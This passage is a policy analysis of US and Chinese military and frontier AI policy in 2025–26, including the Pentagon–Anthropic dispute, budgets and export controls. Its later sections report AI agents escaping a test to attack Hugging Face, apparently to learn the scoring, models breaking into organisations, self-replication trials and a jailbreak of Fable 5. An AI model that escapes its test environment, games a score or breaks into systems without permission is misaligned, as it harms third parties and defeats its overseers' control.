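| 7 days from any refusal | Justify refusing the central AI office's request for data |
| 30 days | Each service and command names three further projects, hands over a catalogue of its data and, for services and combatant commands, appoints an AI lead |
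| 60 days | Submit plans for hiring AI specialists |
| 90 days | Create tests of a model's "objectivity" to use in purchasing |
| About 180 days | Demonstrate each of the seven projects, and start putting an "any lawful use" clause in contracts for AI services |
| 30 days from a model's public release | Have the newest commercial model in use |

Parts of the new policy addressed real problems. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had obtained little data from the military services, and Hegseth gave its successor the power to order the release of data to cleared users. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, argued that the department had used too little AI. They see the policy, including the plan to run xAI's Grok on classified networks, as changing who makes military decisions as well as which tools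 people use.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. His list of "blockers" included data-sharing rules, security approvals, contracting, and testing and certification. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards are internal policy, including the directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Hegseth didn't say that the board would waive that directive, but his description of its powers doesn't rule it out.

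Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what its developers intend, though he may have meant it more loosely. He did not explain how he had compared the two risks. He told the AI office to measure how fast units adopted AI, how much they used it and how it affected their missions, but set no separate measure for errors or accidents. Officers judged mainly on speed and use have little reason to withdraw a system that only partly works. The office's new head, Cameron Stanley, had 30 days to define the speed measures, according to an official article carried by Air University.

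### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Hegseth wanted a contract clause requiring suppliers to accept every lawful use of their AI models. This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, which had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

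On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" and found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

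Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. It also claimed that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had misused a national security law, and had avoided the normal process for ending a contract.

The Pentagon was concerned that a commander might need Anthropic's model, Claude, for a lawful task and find that it refused. It did not accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with the model. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a pro-Pentagon opinion article, summarises the evidence in the court record. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle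 more of this work. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad increased the Pentagon's doubts.

Those refusals support the Pentagon's general worry better than they support its objection to Anthropic's two limits. When a model refuses to process an intercepted message because it mentions violence, its developer can try to fix the fault, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Gov. The ban on autonomous weapons, however, was a deliberate term that the Pentagon knew about, so officials could have planned around it by using another company's model for that work.

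The government had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

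The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the free speech claim because they thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing his terms, not for its views.

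Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems closer to the usual purpose of a supply chain law, catching hidden dangers. The majority's definition of "manipulate" could also cover nearly every AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show a national security risk before excluding one, but a supplier in a contract dispute now has reason to fear exclusion.

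The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the result in San Francisco. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government. Neither decision depended on whether Anthropic is right that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which would need to be settled by testing.

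In 2018 Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and the Pentagon learned that a supplier could withdraw. This time the Pentagon forced the supplier out and gave up a leading developer's models. Hegseth had demanded shortly before that his forces always have the newest models, so he evidently cared even more about who sets the terms of use.

### What "autonomy" means in the budget

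The Pentagon requested $961.6 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $113 billion that depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. For the first time it gave autonomy its own section, officials told DefenseScoop, and the total was $13.4 billion. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* breaks it down:

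| Category, fiscal year 2026 request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Unmanned ships and boats | $1.7 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground systems | $210 million |
| Everything else, mostly software that lets the systems work together | About $1.4 billion |

About 90 per cent of the $13.4 billion was therefore for vehicles and vessels. People steer many of these by remote control, and those may contain very little AI, while software such as Maven uses AI to analyse intelligence without being part of any vehicle. The total is a reasonable measure of the Pentagon's interest in drones but a poor measure of its spending on AI. Comparing it with the $1.8 billion that the department requested for AI in fiscal year 2025 does not show a sevenfold rise in AI funding.

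The $13.4 billion autonomy request was also hard to track through Congress. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes a search of the budget documents that found words such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated" in hundreds of places. Legislators vote on the individual lines, so they never approved or rejected the request as a whole.

Congress approved most of the larger sums proposed for defence. A reconciliation act of July 2025 provided about $150 billion, to be spent over several years. The annual defence act passed that December authorised $900.6 billion, according to Defence Industries' *Top Defense Technology Priorities for 2026 Outlined in FY26 NDAA* (2026). That figure includes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. The annual act only sets policy and spending limits, and most of the money came from a separate spending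 law in February 2026, which provided about $839 billion.

For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than its 2026 budget. The request included $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of that would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office whose funding would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027. This appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

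The increase is about fourfold when measured from the previous year's $13.4 billion, a fairer starting point than the $225.9 million, which was the budget of one small office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure, which the magazine gives as $53.6 billion, combines all the department's unmanned programmes, including purchases, training and maintenance. The fourfold estimate is still rough because the 2027 figure also covers "contested logistics", or supplying forces under attack.

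The money was also uncertain, because the administration's top strategic priority and its biggest technology programme both depended on a new reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet passed. The bill was meant to provide $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion, according to DefenseScoop (2026), including most of the drone money, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Golden Dome, the missile shield at the centre of Hegseth's homeland strategy, had $25 billion in the 2026 request, and in the 2027 request all but about $400 million of its $17.5 billion relied on reconciliation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

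### Little visible money for testing

None of the published autonomy categories is for testing or assurance (gathering evidence that a system will work safely and as intended). Individual drone programmes certainly include some testing money, but the headline figures don't show how much. The reconciliation act of 2025 included $124 million for AI at the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges. That money is for improving the centre's "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could just as easily mean using AI to run tests as testing AI.

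In May 2025 Hegseth reduced independent oversight of weapons by cutting the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous size. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether new weapons work. Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year. The AI commission had concluded in 2021 that military AI needed an entirely new kind of testing. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying far more autonomous equipment and had a smaller independent office to check it.

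### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the administration's main programme for scientific AI, the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He told the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models on scientific data, and AI agents would help them form hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

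The order covered fusion, new materials, biotechnology and chips, among other fields. It also gave new work to the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. In his January memorandum, Hegseth promised to support the platform and use it for military research.

The Energy Department first announced funding for the programme in December 2025. The amount, about $320 million, was small compared with the Pentagon's drone budget or private spending on AI, and the programme relies heavily on companies for the rest. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic, signed agreements to take part that month. Ten weeks later, Trump and Hegseth announced that they were removing Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

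### What Congress required

Congress planned further ahead on AI than Hegseth did. In the defence act for 2026, it banned the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models and ordered a team under the chief AI officer to develop a standard way to assess AI models. It also wanted more virtual environments where military staff can experiment with AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

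An unusual provision required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's job is to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, which could match or exceed people at most mental tasks. It must forecast how such systems might develop, study what rivals are doing, consider how to keep people in control of the systems, and propose policies for adopting them and limiting their risks.

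The committee's task is closer to a traditional defence review than anything in Hegseth's AI memorandum, because it starts with what might change and then asks what the Pentagon should do. But Congress gave the committee until 31 January 2027 to report, more than a year after Hegseth ordered the armed forces to move faster on AI. The deputy secretary of defence co-chairs the committee and also receives the monthly reports on the pace of the seven AI projects.

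## China's AI and security plans

China made AI a national priority in July 2017, a year before the US Congress set up a commission on AI. It has revised its plans since then, most recently in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. These plans are better evidence of what Beijing told its officials to do than of what it spent, because China keeps most military decisions secret and publishes no overall AI budget.

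### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its reasons for developing AI in the New Generation AI Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Other leading countries were making AI a national strategy, and China's own security situation had become "more complex". Officials also wanted a new source of economic growth and help with an ageing population. They acknowledged that although China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, it lacked major original results in basic theory and was behind in algorithms and high-end chips.

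The plan set targets for three dates. A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time.

| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Ahead in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI safety |
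| 2030 | The main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The Chinese targets are mostly sizes of industries, which no ministry can create by order. The Bottom-Up Review of 1993, by contrast, set the number of divisions and ships the Pentagon would keep. In practice, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's central government announces what it wants, local governments and private investors put up money, and many projects fail while some succeed.

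China could plausibly claim to have met the 2025 target, since it only required leading in "some" technologies. The 2030 target is much harder to meet, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models still trailed American ones by several months.

### Civilian technology for the army

The 2017 plan also told civilian and military researchers to share their results and resources. This was part of military–civil fusion, the policy that Washington later cited in its chip rules. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced its present form in 2007. Xi Jinping has made it a central part of his defence programme and wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

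Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, for reasons that remain unclear, but it has kept the goal. In the 2026–2030 plan, officials promise to improve how the military adopts advanced civilian technology.

McFaul and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied who supplies the PLA, using 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties made up 11 of the top 15 contract winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and most of those firms were founded after 2010. The researchers relied on companies' own disclosures, so some of these firms probably have hidden ties to the state.

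These findings partly support Washington's worry about who ends up using American chips, but they don't show that every company serves the PLA. The PLA had to advertise for suppliers, and 3,789 organisations competed for the work. The findings also do not establish whether military–civil fusion brought in the newer companies or they simply saw the PLA as a good customer.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

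Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave the forces modern machines, and informatisation connected them through networks and data. In the third, intelligentisation, AI helps commanders understand that data and act on it faster.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese doctrine treats an enemy military as a system of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) aims to win a war by paralysing this system. To do so, it would strike the points that hold the system together, and it wants AI to help find them.

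Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for tools to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to make and detect deepfakes. The PLA especially values software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because it doubts the quality of its own officers.

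Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to have been experimenting widely. The requests are better evidence of what officers wanted than of what their units can now do, and they would not include secret projects.

According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military lists Chinese investment in AI for unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. Apart from the information campaigns, these uses resemble those in the Pentagon's own AI projects.

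### The plan for 2026 to 2030

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature approved the country's first five-year plan since the American chip controls of 2022 and the rise of chatbots. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, officials write that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever", but they also see opportunities for China in a changing balance of power. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed the plan's confidence, and quotes one who recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still worried about falling too far behind.

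The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Many of these mentions concern "AI+", a programme to use AI in science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan also calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. In the military chapters, officials promise to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent forces and on ways to counter those of an enemy.

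Export controls have made self-reliance more urgent, although officials had already identified chips as a weakness in 2017. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, argues in the same forum that the controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the chips it has. The plan would connect data centres in a national network so that work can move to idle machines. It would also encourage organisations to rent computing from large cloud companies. The rate of cloud use among Chinese organisations is about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in America.

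Schaefer thinks this is where the state can help most, because making better chips is now an engineering problem that officials can do little to speed up. The government is also trying to create demand for Chinese chips. It has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in public purchasing, according to Charles Sun of Yale. Some data centres that use Chinese processors have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

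The plan gives very little detail on what will lose funding or attention. The clearest candidate is data-centre construction by local governments, which Beijing now wants to control. Local governments have rushed to build these centres, often without enough customers or power.

### Why the spending estimates differ

There is no reliable total for Chinese government spending on AI. The available estimates count different things, and people often quote the largest ones as if they covered AI alone.

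McFaul and his colleagues found contracts whose prices totalled $535.5 million over two years. That total excludes secret contracts and the roughly one quarter of notices that gave no price, and notices were missing for early 2023. The number of awards rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the paper gives the increase as 16 per cent.

An older CSET study classed 1.9 per cent of the contracts it examined from April to November 2020 as related to AI or autonomy, and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. That is about six times the yearly average in the newer study, but the two figures are compatible. The newer one covers only visible contracts with a price, while the older one is a minimum for all military AI buying, presumably calculated by assuming that hidden purchases resemble visible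 ones.

Either amount is small compared with China's total military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. The announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year in power, according to the US Department of Defense (2025).

Another CSET paper estimated China's public spending on civilian AI research in 2018 by combining finance ministry figures with data on two major science programmes. The estimate was of the same order as American plans for fiscal year 2020. This undercut the common belief that China was vastly outspending the United States, but the estimate is now very old.

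Most of the money in the recent AI boom has gone into data centres and chips. Bank of America forecast that China would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI in 2025, including $56 billion from government and $24 billion from internet companies (Tech Wire Asia, 2025).

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025. The plan was still under early discussion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It would average about $59 billion a year, while large American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to the same report. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since Chinese companies also invest outside the plan.

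| Source | What it counts | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | Published military AI contracts, 2023–24 | $535.5 million over two years | Omits secret and unpriced contracts |
| CSET, 2020 contracts | All military AI equipment | Over $1.6 billion a year | A minimum, based on eight months of contracts |
| Tech Wire Asia | Public and private AI investment, 2025 | $84 billion to $98 billion | A forecast made by a bank |
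| Trivium China | Data infrastructure | $295 billion over five years | An official projection of total investment |

Two much larger figures cover more than AI. The central government's 2025 budget for all science and technology was 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state-backed investment funds have gathered commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan over two decades. These cover many industries, and the money isn't always spent. The CSET paper on 2018 estimated that private AI companies received at most a few billion dollars a year from such funds.

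### Rules on what AI can say

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about politically forbidden content, foreign hackers or a model that escapes human control. It is often unclear from English translations which is meant.

China's strictest AI rules first focused on content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

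In December 2025, regulators then published draft rules for human-like AI services, such as AI companions. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide.

China's five-year plan calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. But its security chapters put political security first, which means protecting the Communist Party's hold on power. That priority helps explain why China has had detailed tests for forbidden answers from AI models since 2024, while much of its work on dangerous capabilities is voluntary.

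### Work on frontier risks

Chinese official bodies recognise the more extreme dangers of AI. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers AI that helps with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that people can no longer control. The framework is guidance, so companies risk less by ignoring it than by ignoring the content rules.

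Much of the practical work comes from universities and laboratories. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models, one American and one Chinese, could make working copies of themselves when told to do so. The Chinese model succeeded in 90 per cent of trials and the American one in 50 per cent. Copying files on a prepared computer is much easier than keeping a model running on the open internet, so the trials showed little more than one of the skills a model would need to do that.

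In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. They tested models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and deception. No model crossed the framework's "red lines", which mark dangers the two organisations consider intolerable.

China gained a rough counterpart to the British and American testing institutes in February 2025, when several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing laboratories and universities, which gives it plenty of expertise but makes it harder for foreigners to know who speaks for the government.

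Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, and China has pledged in its five-year plan to promote it. The plan also includes an AI platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and an effort to spread open-source technology. The organisation could help poorer countries use AI and agree on safety rules. It would also help China win customers and influence technical standards, much as the US government hopes to do by exporting American AI.

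### General AI or AI everywhere

Chinese policy documents offer limited evidence that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a claim Americans often use to justify faster AI development. The five-year plan gives "AI+" its own chapter, with examples ranging from crop breeding to elderly care, while the section on models merely encourages "exploring pathways towards general AI". The government's 2026 work report, which covers the year's immediate tasks, does not mention AGI, according to the writer Johanna Costigan in the DigiChina forum.

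Costigan argues that Beijing considers AGI worth studying but does not want to stake its economy on it. She adds that the Chinese term suggests a system with many uses more than one with a human-like mind, but this is weak evidence because Chinese companies use the same term for AGI. She also calls the line about pathways the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but the plan's section on brain research promises to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

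Beijing's decision in 2025 to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that officials did not expect the next few years to decide who would control AGI. If they had, they would probably have taken every chip they could get. They may have been bargaining with Washington or had unusual faith in Huawei, but their choice fits better with a long effort to build a domestic industry.

Other evidence suggests more ambitious goals. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI. Officials plan to study building very large computing clusters, which would be useful for training the most capable models. China may also be focusing on efficiency more because it is short of chips than because it prefers that approach, in which case its aims could change as Huawei's chipmaking improves. Public plans would also omit any secret programme.

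Beijing seems mainly to want AI used widely across the economy, while keeping open the possibility of developing general AI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. American policymakers therefore have weak grounds for treating China as a single developer racing for AGI. They still have reason to worry about Chinese models, because a company can produce one with dangerous cyber skills while trying only to sell better software.

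### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He wrote that a slowdown would need China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

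Beijing's response to the Anthropic CEO's essay was hostile, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A senior security official accused "certain nations" in his own essay of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

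These objections were mainly to the parts of the proposal aimed at China. Beijing had good reason to refuse a deal that would slow its companies while leaving them short of chips, because such a deal would help preserve the American lead. Its response to a slowdown without those conditions is harder to predict, but the five-year plan repeatedly promises to accelerate AI, which suggests that Chinese leaders would be reluctant even then. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he did not mention slowing down in the remarks Global Times reported.

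## Washington's response to more capable models in 2026, and its talks with Beijing

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its newest AI models. By the end of November it had reversed that order, reached an accord with six AI companies, set up a task force and agreed with China to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It did all of this by executive action. Officials were reacting partly to the new models' capabilities and partly to what some of them had already done.

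### Stronger models and escaped agents

Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit software flaws so quickly that the company at first gave it only to selected partners, to protect critical software, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for a limited group and Fable 5, with more safeguards, for the public. Anyone who found a general way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak, could in principle get Mythos 5's capabilities from Fable 5.

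That summer AI agents also got into real computer systems without permission. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test that should have kept them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

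Nobody has suggested that a foreign government was behind these incidents. They happened at leading American companies, and OpenAI took a week to trace one of them to itself. The incidents all became public after the June order, so they can't explain it, but they seem to have influenced the autumn decisions. Under its reported charter, for example, the new task force is to consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches.

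### The June suspension

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the letter that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

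*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Gold reports that the partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

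Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The American government, Britain's AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its release and found no general way around them. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

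Outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right, because the government's letter gave no details of the flaw. But a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy either way, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Rozenshtein points out that the order also shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The Commerce Department seems to have chosen export law because it was the quickest power available.

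The order was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the administration's policy. Ten days earlier, Trump had set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. Pete Hegseth, who had spent months trying to remove Anthropic from defence work, publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that officials were punishing the company, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

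On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The promise about future models may matter more than the suspension did, because it gives the government some influence over releases without any law providing for it. Lutnick did not say what would happen if Anthropic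 and the government disagreed about a release.

The government made only a request of OpenAI, but the company had just seen what an order could do to a competitor. OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small group of approved partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### Is answering a question an export?

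The June order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls it unprecedented. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security explains that the department had already sent these letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

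It was less clear that Anthropic had exported anything. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule fits a foreign employee who can copy a model's weights, but an ordinary customer only sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The Commerce Department could argue that the answers are enough. A competitor can train its own model on huge numbers of them, a process called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Some answers might also contain information needed to build things the government already controls, such as equipment for cyberattacks.

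Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained. The department's export office, BIS, said in 2016 that the mere possibility of seeing technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. It also exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer probably isn't a controlled release just because someone could use it for distillation.

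The letter also had narrower problems. One provision it cited deals with military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreigners who were not lawful residents and named no military intelligence use. The department also cited its power to temporarily control emerging technology, which is broader but still applies to exports. The one control written specifically for model weights was part of Biden's diffusion rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

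Rozenshtein was somewhat more favourable to the government and called its legal authority plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. He too doubted that remote use of a model was an export, and the same doubt applies to the November rule on rented chips. On 23 June, a company sued over the June order, and the government withdrew it a week later. The court then probably had little reason to settle the question, so officials could try the same argument again.

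Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He wanted a law with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order gave the government the power he had described but included almost none of those protections.

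### The accord with six companies

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, according to press reports. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

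The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The order makes no technical claim about any system.

The accord resembles financial auditing, in which a company pays an independent firm to check its accounts. Investors trust that arrangement because the law sets accounting standards, regulators inspect the auditors, and executives can go to prison for lying. AI auditors have no agreed standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety procedures before the summer's incidents, and an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without knowing whether they were any good.

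A voluntary promise can still be useful. A board that has to read an auditor's report will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might be in legal trouble, depending on how specific its claims were and whether the commission wanted to pursue them.

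The administration was content to leave most of the work to the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview published on 3 October that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility, and called warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

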